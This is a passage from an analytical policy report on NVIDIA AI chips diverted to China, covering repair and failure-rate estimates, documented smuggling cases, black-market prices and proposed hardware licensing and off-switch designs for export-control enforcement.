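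NVIDIA told Reuters that only it and its partners can provide the support that customers need, and that using restricted products without that support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade is evidence against the technical claim, at least for the H100 and A100. It is weaker evidence for newer systems, which may be harder for outsiders to repair. As for the economics, traders told Reuters that buyers in China were paying more than three million yuan for a server with eight B200s, which NVIDIA will not service. Those buyers evidently expected to make or save more than they spent, though they may be wrong.

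### How quickly does a cluster shrink?

The effect of losing warranty replacements can be roughly estimated. If an owner starts with 10,000 chips, never gets another, and loses a fixed share *r* of the remaining chips each year, the number left after three years is 10,000 × (1 − *r*)³. That is about 9,130 chips at a loss of 3 per cent a year, and about 7,540 at 9 per cent.

If the failures are spread evenly through each year, the cluster also does about 4 per cent less work over the three years at the lower failure rate than it would have done with no failures, and about 13 per cent less at the higher rate. Most of the chips still work at the end of that period. Even after six years, the cluster would have about 8,330 working chips at the lower rate and 5,680 at the higher one.

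Choosing the failure rates is the hard part, because most published figures count interrupted jobs rather than dead chips. In large training runs, thousands of GPUs work in step, and each waits for the others' results. *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the failure of a single server can disrupt such a job. Operators therefore save the state of the training at regular intervals. After a failure, they replace whatever failed or restart it, which is often all a GPU needs, and resume from the last saved state.

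Not every hardware failure that interrupts training destroys a chip. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates in *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* that an H100 has a failure that holds up training about once in 50,000 hours, including failures from which the hardware recovers. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have around 1,750 failures a year. If each one destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose over 17 per cent of its chips annually. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, a talk by two NVIDIA engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026) likewise treat a failure every day as normal in a fleet of more than 10,000 GPUs.

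The 9 per cent rate comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. A forum discussion at Tom's Hardware, *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory contributed to failures*, reproduces Meta's counts for 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused 72. The total equals 1.3 per cent of the number of chips, or about 9 per cent over a full year. Including rarer kinds of GPU fault raises the yearly figure to around 11 per cent. As one participant points out, not all of these faults would require a new GPU, so 9 per cent is better treated as a pessimistic assumption than as a measured rate of permanent failure.

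Evidence for a rate near 3 per cent is weaker but comes from several sources. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned web page, uses published studies to estimate permanent losses at about 2.5 and 4 per cent a year. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites someone whose university cluster had run for six years with fewer than 20 per cent of its GPUs failing, or less than 4 per cent a year. He also reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s. But an owner can replace individual GPUs and keep the server in service, so the claim does not show that all the GPUs survived.

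Error rates also differ between GPU generations and between parts of the same GPU, so a single loss rate for "AI chips" hides this variation. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on an academic system with 1,056 A100s and H100s. H100s had memory errors about three times as often as A100s, but their other critical hardware was much more reliable.

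Evidence from China's repair trade suggests a higher fault rate. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Taken literally, this means that between a fifth and a half of a cluster's GPUs need repair each year. For 10,000 chips, that would be roughly 170 to 420 repairs a month, fewer than the 500 a month that one Shenzhen company says it can handle. If each repair cost 10 per cent of the chip's original price, the annual bill would be 2 to 5 per cent of what the chips cost. The owner would notice that expense but would rarely switch the cluster off because of it.

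Repair would also slow the shrinkage. If 9 per cent of chips failed each year, as in the pessimistic estimate, and repairers could save half of them, the loss would fall to 4.5 per cent a year and about 8,710 chips would remain after three years. An owner can also buy spare chips at the start, or take working parts from GPUs that are beyond repair.

All these losses occur whether or not NVIDIA revokes the chips' identities. A diverted chip has no warranty from the day its holder switches it on, and revocation does not make it wear out faster. The attrition example therefore measures the losses from being cut off from the manufacturer. Revocation adds to those losses only if it helps NVIDIA recognise and refuse diverted chips it would otherwise have serviced by mistake.

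### What revocation costs the owner

Losing customers could hurt a company more than losing replacement chips, if large customers begin to insist on up-to-date revocation checks. Banks and hospitals that already want confidential computing are the most likely to insist, since they would be running the checks anyway. A company with revoked GPUs would have to turn these customers away or serve them from other machines.

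An owner that uses the chips for its own research has no customers to lose. According to BNN Bloomberg, tenders show that the Chinese government and military have bought banned NVIDIA chips. Such buyers would probably use the chips themselves.

Revocation could also lower the chips' resale price. If the owner expected to recover a third of the purchase price after three years and revocation halved that, the owner would lose a sixth of the purchase price, far more than the chips' yearly repair bill. No public evidence shows how large the discount would be, and a buyer who plans to put the chips in another closed cluster has little reason to care about revocation. Even lawful used equipment may come without a warranty. NVIDIA, for example, does not extend the warranty on its small DGX Spark computer to second-hand buyers.

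These losses would add up to a real penalty for many holders. A cloud company that bought diverted chips to rent them out, offer leading proprietary models and sell the hardware after a few years could lose money on all three. If it expected revocation, it might decide not to buy. Lower resale prices would also reduce what smugglers could charge, which might discourage some smuggling.

Revocation penalizes an owner much less if it has already bought its chips and runs its own or open-weight models on them. It has no key to lose, its existing customers don't check, and NVIDIA would refuse it service with or without a revocation. The owner loses only some resale value and the option of borrowing a proprietary model later, neither of which affects how much computing the cluster can do this year. Revocation therefore does almost nothing to stop a closed cluster from training or running a model,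 but it can help make diversion less profitable, and it would help more if model developers and large customers routinely demanded attestation.

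## What do the known cases of diverted chips show?

Revocation should have little effect on a chip whose holder already has the models and data it wants. Indictments, trade records and press investigations give only limited evidence of whether diverted chips end up with such holders. They contain a good deal about how chips reached China, less about who has them, and almost nothing about how the holders run them.

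NVIDIA no longer disputes that smuggling happens, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip*, 2025). He argued that systems weighing nearly two tons were easy to track.

Huang gave up that position before Congress in December 2026. Accounts of a closed House session on 1 December differ slightly. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that he admitted NVIDIA's own chips had been smuggled. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), a Democrat who was in the room recalls him conceding only that some American AI chips had been diverted. Huang explicitly referred to NVIDIA's chips at a public Senate hearing two days later, saying, "Regretfully,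 I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026).

Jensen Huang denied that NVIDIA had knowingly diverted anything, and the hearings ended without a finding against the company. They also left it unclear who at NVIDIA would decide that a chip had been diverted. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not.

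### Estimates of the total

The most detailed estimate comes from Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026). She estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so the median estimate for the number of actual chips is lower, at about 466,000. If the estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

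Juniewicz estimated the total in two ways. From the export side, she listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, then adjusted down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected cases. From the Chinese side, she multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each probably handled. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and about 700,000 from the Chinese side.

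The two calculations agree fairly well, but they use some of the same news stories, and the export-side one depends heavily on a guess about how much diversion has been detected. Juniewicz assumes between 10 and 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper figure). Her median of about 25 per cent draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The alleged cases alone add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, and both quantities are alleged or inferred.

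Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with hers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents.

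China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling on that scale but doesn't establish it, because two countries' trade figures can disagree for other reasons.

After researchers published Chinese military procurement records, NVIDIA spokesman John Rizzo said the quantity of chips in them was minuscule because advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000, Tom's Hardware reported. That is a fair reply about those records, but it doesn't apply to the whole trade in diverted chips, for which the low end of Epoch AI's range is 211,000.

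### Super Micro servers and relabelled GPUs

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors gave a specific figure for only part of the diversion, alleging that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted within a few weeks in spring 2025.

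They also allege that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to see. Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies. This works only if the inspector relies on the stickers. A dummy has no GPU and so no private key, and an inspector who switched the machines on and requested an attestation from each would have received none. Chip identity is useful here because someone has access to the place where the chips are supposed to be. It would not have given the inspector any control over the real servers, which were in China by then.

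Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is the strongest proof in the case, but it covers only his own conduct. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and his trial is set for 2 November 2026, while Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The same article identifies the alleged recipient as the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving the servers. Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

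In a smaller investigation in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. EIN Presswire's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, which carries the prosecutors' announcement, values the H100s and H200s they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia with false paperwork, and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips in the case.

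The relabelling is alleged in a related case against Fanyue Gong. Prosecutors say his workers removed NVIDIA's labels from GPUs in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for an invented company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them do it in New Jersey in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. As of December 2025, Gong was in custody awaiting trial.

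Relabeling the chips did not change the keys in their fuses, so an attestation would still have identified each GPU. But nobody in a warehouse or at a border normally powers up a boxed GPU to request an attestation, and the agents stopped these chips by seizing them.

What happened to Hsu's chips after they arrived is unknown. The US attorney said such chips can be used for weapons design and drones. But prosecutors did not speculate about what anyone was doing with these particular chips or whether a foreign government was involved, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

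### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and late 2025. NVIDIA's checks of Megaspeed's data centres found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed capacity.

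The figure usually cited for the case is this difference of about 50,000 GPUs. It is a gap in an inventory, which can have innocent causes. Huang told the Senate that chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months before being installed. He also said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA inspect all the boxes, after which Teter put the company on a no-sale list. Epoch AI sensibly accounts for the doubt by letting the number of diverted chips range from zero to 50,000.

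C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that analyses trade and corporate records, values Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and says only that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites C4ADS but treats the whole sum as the value of chips that went to China.

In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder (*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, The Straits Times). A local company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The bank's filing included the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database. The database listed the manufacturer as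 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, which declined to name the first buyer. Another company at the site listed a server with GB200 chips and 32 servers with H200s.

Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted this hardware, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of early December 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments were conducting a criminal investigation and Singapore was looking into false declarations, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The United States had also put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Huang maintained that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

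### Universities, the military and DeepSeek

Purchasing records identify end users, which most smuggling cases do not. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. Little-known companies supplied the chips as part of larger contracts. C4ADS separately traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

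A larger set of records comes from the data company WireScreen. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found 374 companies involved, including state-owned enterprises, shell companies and commercial middlemen. The buyers included units of the People's Liberation Army and defence universities.

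These numbers are small, and C4ADS says its own almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. They still matter for revocation, because a military laboratory is the kind of owner most likely to keep its computers off outside networks and run its own software. This is an inference from the type of buyer, since a purchase record doesn't show what network the chips went into.

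In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China claimed that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had relied on tens of thousands of NVIDIA chips that US rules restrict. This is weaker evidence of diversion than it first appears, because a chip that is restricted today may never have been diverted. NVIDIA sold A100s lawfully in China until 2022.

The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports a more recent claim about Blackwell chips, which NVIDIA has never been free to sell in China without a licence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, says that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers trained their newest models on them. He argues that the random numbers a model starts from depend on the type of GPU that generates them, and that traces of them survive in the published weights. He made the claim in a post on X, and The Blaze cites no independent test of it. Even if DePue is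 right about the type of GPU, the weights wouldn't show which country it was in, and Chinese developers can rent Blackwell chips abroad.

### Chips that stay abroad

Many of the restricted chips that Chinese companies use have never entered China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state near Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Epoch AI leaves chips used this way out of its estimate because such leasing was generally legal when the estimate was published, subject to rules on end use and sanctioned customers.

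A well-documented case shows how a company that rents chips depends on the operator of the servers. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on rented NVIDIA servers and planned to take the results home. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Malaysia's trade ministry was verifying the account. The Chinese company had earlier signed its rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reported that when Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian operator asked the Chinese company to register a company in Malaysia, and it did.

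Carrying the data by hand avoided sending it over a network, but the operator could still set conditions or turn the customer away. A renter in this position does not have a closed cluster. Governments can also reach the renter through the operator. Since mid-November 2026, US rules have required data centres abroad to identify end users in China and several other countries.

Revocation would not suit these cases. If the GPUs are where their export licence allows, they are not diverted, and NVIDIA has no grounds for revoking their identities. The operator can instead close the customer's account, which takes effect immediately and leaves the chips available to other customers.

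Megaspeed's GPUs may fall into both categories. Inspectors and local authorities can reach the GPUs that NVIDIA counted in Megaspeed's data centres. If some of the missing 50,000 are in China, their holders may not depend on anyone outside.

### Would anyone have checked the chips?

The table sorts the cases by whether the end user would have met a party that checks chip identity.

| Chips | Alleged or known holder | Reported use | Party that might check identity |
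|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Alibaba, which denies it | Unknown | Cloud customers, if they asked for attestation |
| Hsu's H100s and H200s | Not named | Unknown | Unknown |
| Megaspeed's missing GPUs | Unknown | Unknown, and possibly still in boxes | Unknown |
| GB300 rack in Shanghai | Shanghai Shuoyao | Installed in a data centre and pledged for a loan | The bank, which recorded a serial number |
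| University and military purchases | Research institutions and army units | Not described in detail | Probably nobody |
| DeepSeek's alleged Blackwell chips | DeepSeek, or a company it rents from | Training its own models | Nobody if it owns them, the operator if it rents |
| GPUs rented in Malaysia | Malaysian operators | Training for Chinese companies | The operator |

Revocation would most hurt a holder that runs someone else's model under terms that require attestation, but none of the holders in China is known to do so. Alibaba and DeepSeek develop their own models and publish the weights of many of them. They have customers, but few customers of an AI service can check the GPUs it runs on.

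The Shanghai bank's loan is the most instructive case. The bank was an outside party with money at stake in one particular rack, and it recorded the rack's serial number. It still made the loan, although nobody could lawfully ship the hardware to China without a US licence. Revocation would matter to such a lender only if it lowered the rack's price in a forced sale.

NVIDIA's engineers are another possible check. Epoch AI quotes a news report about a $120 million order that a broker calling himself William arranged for a Chinese electrical-appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by NVIDIA staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. The staff could have checked the chips' identity if the visit took place and someone had asked them to.

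Nobody has published even a rough estimate of how many diverted chips are in air-gapped sites or closed clusters. Customs data and indictments track goods only as far as a buyer or a border, so they don't show how the buyer then connects the machines.

The known cases are probably also a skewed sample and, if anything, include too few closed clusters. Sellers have to advertise to find customers, and a company that borrows against its servers has to file papers. An organisation that imports chips through its own shell company, pays cash and uses them itself is much harder to spot. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through brokers and dealers, so perhaps a fifth would reach their users by these less visible routes.

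None of these accounts describes NVIDIA revoking a diverted chip's certificate, so they don't show what a holder does after revocation. The cases fit the argument that revocation has little effect in a closed cluster, but they don't test it directly.

### What buyers pay without official support

Prices are better evidence on NVIDIA's claim that smuggled chips are a bad investment. In mid-2025 a rack of B200s cost around $489,000 in China, about 50 per cent more than in the United States, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The racks came with the parts and software needed to connect them to an existing data centre, and some sellers offered a test to prove the racks worked.

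By October 2026 the reported price of a B300 rack was about $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. The buyer in China pays about $2.2 million extra for a machine without NVIDIA's warranty or support. Chinese repairers' charges for older GPUs suggest annual repair costs of up to 5 per cent of the ordinary price, which would be $30,000 for a B300 rack. Repairs to a B300 may well cost more than that, but they would have to cost vastly more to determine whether the purchase made sense.

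These buyers clearly see substantial value in an unsupported rack. Some could presumably have rented lawful chips abroad, so the price also suggests that they value possessing the hardware or expect renting to become harder. Part of the premium must come from scarcity. The two prices are for different GPUs, but a rise from 1.5 times to more than 4.5 times the ordinary price is what one would expect if prosecutions and seizures had cut supply while demand kept growing.

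The October price can't show how much less a revoked rack would sell for, because no seller in a reported sale admitted that NVIDIA had revoked the rack.

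## Could a chip enforce revocation on itself without a connection?

A chip could enforce something close to revocation on itself if its maker had designed it to stop working without fresh permission. Researchers have published several such designs since 2024. They would work even in a building with no network connection, because the owner could carry the permissions in as small files. So far the designs are mainly proposals, and nobody can remotely add them to a chip whose holder doesn't want them.

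### Stop orders and permissions that lapse

Suppose a government learns that smugglers have moved 10,000 chips to a forbidden buyer. The most direct response would be a stop order, a signed message instructing the chips to shut down. Even if the manufacturer had built the chips to obey such an order, they would keep working until it reached them. An air-gapped cluster has no outside connection to carry the order, and the owner of a connected cluster runs the network and can block it.

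*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that stops unless it has recently received permission to continue, because nobody can reliably deliver an "off" signal to shielded, unconnected chips in an unknown place. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the train control that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. To stop the chips, an authority declines to sign the next permission, so there is no "off" message for the holder to block.

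Delay also favours the authority when the chip needs a permission that expires. The permission runs out even if no update reaches the chip, whereas a stored certificate status can hide a revocation until an update arrives.

A cluster of such chips would not be closed, even if it were air-gapped, because its owner would depend on whoever signs the permissions.

### How an offline licence works

This scheme is usually called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, also by James Petrie, describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small digital file that the chip reads, separate from the export licence a government grants to a seller.

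O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide any such scheme into a licence, a meter that counts how much the chip has been used, and an action that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. In the firmware design, these parts work together as follows:

1. **Request.** The owner collects the device ID of each chip and sends the IDs to a regulator by email or through a website. The regulator may also ask for the owner's name, the chips' location and their purpose.
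2. **Signing.** If the regulator approves, it writes a licence for each chip, containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. It signs the licence with its private key, and the owner copies the file into the cluster.
3. **Check on the chip.** After the chip has verified its firmware, it looks for a licence. The device ID must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the signed firmware. Without a valid licence, the chip returns an error message and does no computing.
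4. **Metering.** The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle.
5. **Expiry.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it stays halted.

The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

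The device ID stops an owner from running multiple chips on one licence, and the licence number stops a chip from using the same licence twice. A regulator that learns of a diversion needs no separate revocation step. It rejects the next licence request, and the chips can run only until they use up what remains of their current licences.

The paper does not specify who the regulator should be, but advises against the manufacturer, which might be reluctant to upset a customer by refusing a licence. The manufacturer could still distribute the licences once the regulator had signed them. The scheme could also require several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge one.

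An expired licence can also slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 such GPUs would then do the work of 100. Ansari compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product through which customers pay to unlock functions already present in their processors. Chips that need a licence for some of their functions are therefore already on sale, though for a different purpose.

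### What the chip needs

A licence that expired on a fixed date would work only if the chip had a clock that kept time while the power was off and that its holder could not set back. O'Gara and colleagues list such clocks among the components that still need research.

A licence counted in operations or clock cycles avoids this problem, because the chip only has to count its own activity. The count stops when the chip is off, so a holder who runs the chips half the time can make a 30-day licence last 60 calendar days, but gets no extra computing.

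The firmware design uses clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been running. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives, including arithmetic operations, transfers to memory and energy use. Measuring several of these at once would let the chip compare the readings and detect a faulty or falsified meter.

The firmware design depends on a few security features:

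- The chip must verify that the manufacturer signed its firmware, since unsigned firmware could simply leave the licence check out.
- It must also reject older firmware that the manufacturer signed before the licence check existed. Engineers call this rollback protection.
- It needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the holder cannot rewrite. The device ID and the record of used licences go there.

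Attestation would also help. Before signing more licences, the regulator could require a chip to report which firmware it runs and which licences it has used.

The paper infers from NVIDIA's product documents that the H100 already has the essential features, but it could not establish how much protected memory is free. If the chip records each licence by permanently setting one bit, there may be room for only tens or hundreds of licences over its life. Running continuously for five years would take 61 licences of 30 days each, which might fit. It would take 261 weekly licences or more than 1,800 daily ones.

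Restarts make this worse because, in the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. A chip that restarted every week would use 52 licences a year instead of 12, and would exhaust a five-year supply of bits in about 14 months.

The paper proposes a way round the shortage. Each time the chip starts up, it generates a request containing a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. The regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that number. The chip then doesn't need a record of old licences, because an old reply won't match a new number. But an air-gapped site has to send a request out and bring a reply back every time a chip restarts.

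### How much computing could a diverted cluster still do?

A licence does not stop diverted chips at once. The holder can use them until the authorities discover the diversion, and then until the last licence runs out. The most computing the holder can get is

N × r × (D + T)

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each performs per second, D is the time until the authorities discover the diversion, and T is the running time that one licence allows. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every chip received a full licence just before the discovery.

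The table compares what 10,000 chips could do under different conditions if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in a large training run.

| Case | Running time | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day licence, diversion discovered immediately | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 30-day licence, diversion discovered after 90 days | 120 days | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| No licence, first three years, no chip failures | 1,095 days | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

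For comparison, 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3, a model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s come to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations at the same assumed rate per chip. The 30-day licence alone would let the diverted cluster do about a third of that amount, and 120 days would let it do about a third more than that amount.

According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. One 30-day licence for 10,000 chips allows just enough operations to exceed that threshold.

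Without a licence, nothing in the chip limits how many operations it can do. The table gives a figure for three years, but the total would keep rising until the chips wore out. Even if 3 to 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, as estimated earlier, the cluster would do between 3.3 and 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in three years, at least eight times as many as in the 120-day case.

In the 120-day case, the time to discovery matters more than the length of the licence. Cutting the licence from 30 days to one would reduce the total from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵, while halving the time to discovery from 90 days to 45 would reduce it to 2.6 × 10²⁵. If discovery took a year, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and the licence would account for less than a tenth of it.

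A delay of a year is realistic. The company that allegedly posed as the end user in the Super Micro case bought servers in 2024 and 2025. It could also have applied for licences and passed them on to the real users in China. But it would have had to repeat the lie at every renewal and keep getting licences to the chips for as long as they ran. If an inspection found chips missing, the regulator could refuse the next request without knowing where they had gone.

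The formula assumes that each chip has only one licence at a time. A regulator might issue spares so that lawful clusters don't stop after every restart, and a holder could save them. With three spares of 30 days each, the chips could run for 120 days after discovery instead of 30. If discovery took 90 days, the total would rise from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 7.3 × 10²⁵. The regulator could limit this stockpiling by refusing to sign new licences without attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones.

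The rate *r* is also an assumption. A meter that counts clock cycles does not measure how much useful work the chip does in each cycle, so a holder with better software gets more useful work from the same licence. A strict upper limit would use the chip's peak rate, which for an H100 is more than twice the rate assumed here.

Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that trend has continued, a leading training run at the end of 2026 uses more than 20 times as much as Llama 3 did, and a limit of 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations would keep the holder from training a competitive model. The holder could still download an open-weight model that somebody else has already trained. But the chips have to keep running for that model to answer questions, so it stops when the last licence expires.

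### Off-switches throughout the chip

The firmware design relies on one check, and if that check doesn't work, the whole chip runs without restriction. Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a minor but essential function, such as an addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has permission.

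When the chip powers up, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates its own nonce, the chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authority. The authority signs a licence for each nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuitry, then increases its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops working. Since a large computation uses every part of the chip, a few stopped blocks spoil the result.

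Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Physical attacks on a chip's keys and locking circuits remain a concern for every design of this kind.

In an air-gapped cluster, the embedded design's main advantage is that the holder cannot stockpile licence files. Each licence matches one nonce, and the chip generates new nonces whenever it restarts, so files saved from before a restart no longer work. The holder has only the running time that the authority has already approved for the current session, and loses it if the power is cut.

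This matters particularly for smuggled hardware, because servers have to be unplugged for shipping. Servers with embedded off-switches would arrive with no allowance, even if the original buyer had renewed their licences the day before. The new holder would have to send fresh nonces back through the original buyer, and renewal would depend on the authority still believing the chips were in the right place. If the authority discovered the diversion while the servers were in transit, the new holder would get no computing from them.

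The design is harder to operate. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so even an air-gapped site would need to exchange data with the authority several times a month. He estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip. That seems low for his larger versions, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes total 160 kilobytes. Someone could carry either amount out on a storage device, but lawful owners of air-gapped sites have reasons to object to any regular outflow of data.

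### Chips that refuse unknown partners

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data at high speed, so the manufacturer could also restrict the connections between chips. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a way to do this in 2024, called a fixed set. The manufacturer groups chips into a pod, and each chip can exchange data at high speed with the others in its pod but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari says the US agency that administers export controls has raised the idea of limiting traffic outside the pod to less than one gigabyte a second. The links between H100s in the same server are hundreds of times faster than that.

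In a fixed set, chips use their identities to check one another against a list of the only partners they may accept. The manufacturer completes this list before the sale, so the checks work inside a closed cluster without outside updates. Ordinary revocation doesn't reach such a cluster, because it relies on a list of chips to refuse, which fails when the latest version doesn't arrive.

But a fixed set contains nothing that expires, so if smugglers move an entire pod, it will work as well as before for as long as the hardware lasts. If NVIDIA had sold the GB300 rack found in Shanghai as a fixed set, all 72 of its chips could still work together. The restriction would affect somebody who wanted to combine 139 such racks, or about 10,000 chips, for one training run, but it would hardly affect somebody running an open-weight model that fits on a single rack.

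The design might affect a diverted pod most when a chip fails, because the other chips will not recognise its replacement. O'Gara and colleagues note that the design needs some way to swap in new parts, and list how to do this securely as an open question. A lawful owner could presumably ask the manufacturer to authorise a replacement, but a holder of smuggled chips could not. At the pessimistic failure rate of 9 per cent a year, a pod of 72 chips would lose six or seven in its first year and have about 54 left after three years. Independent repairers could slow the decline by mending the original chips, but could not replace them with others.

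O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip authenticates its partners and accepts connections up to an adjustable limit. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the limit. A lawful customer would want to receive a message raising the limit, so delivering it would be easy. But lowering a smuggler's limit would involve the same delivery problem as any other stop order, unless the higher limit expired automatically.

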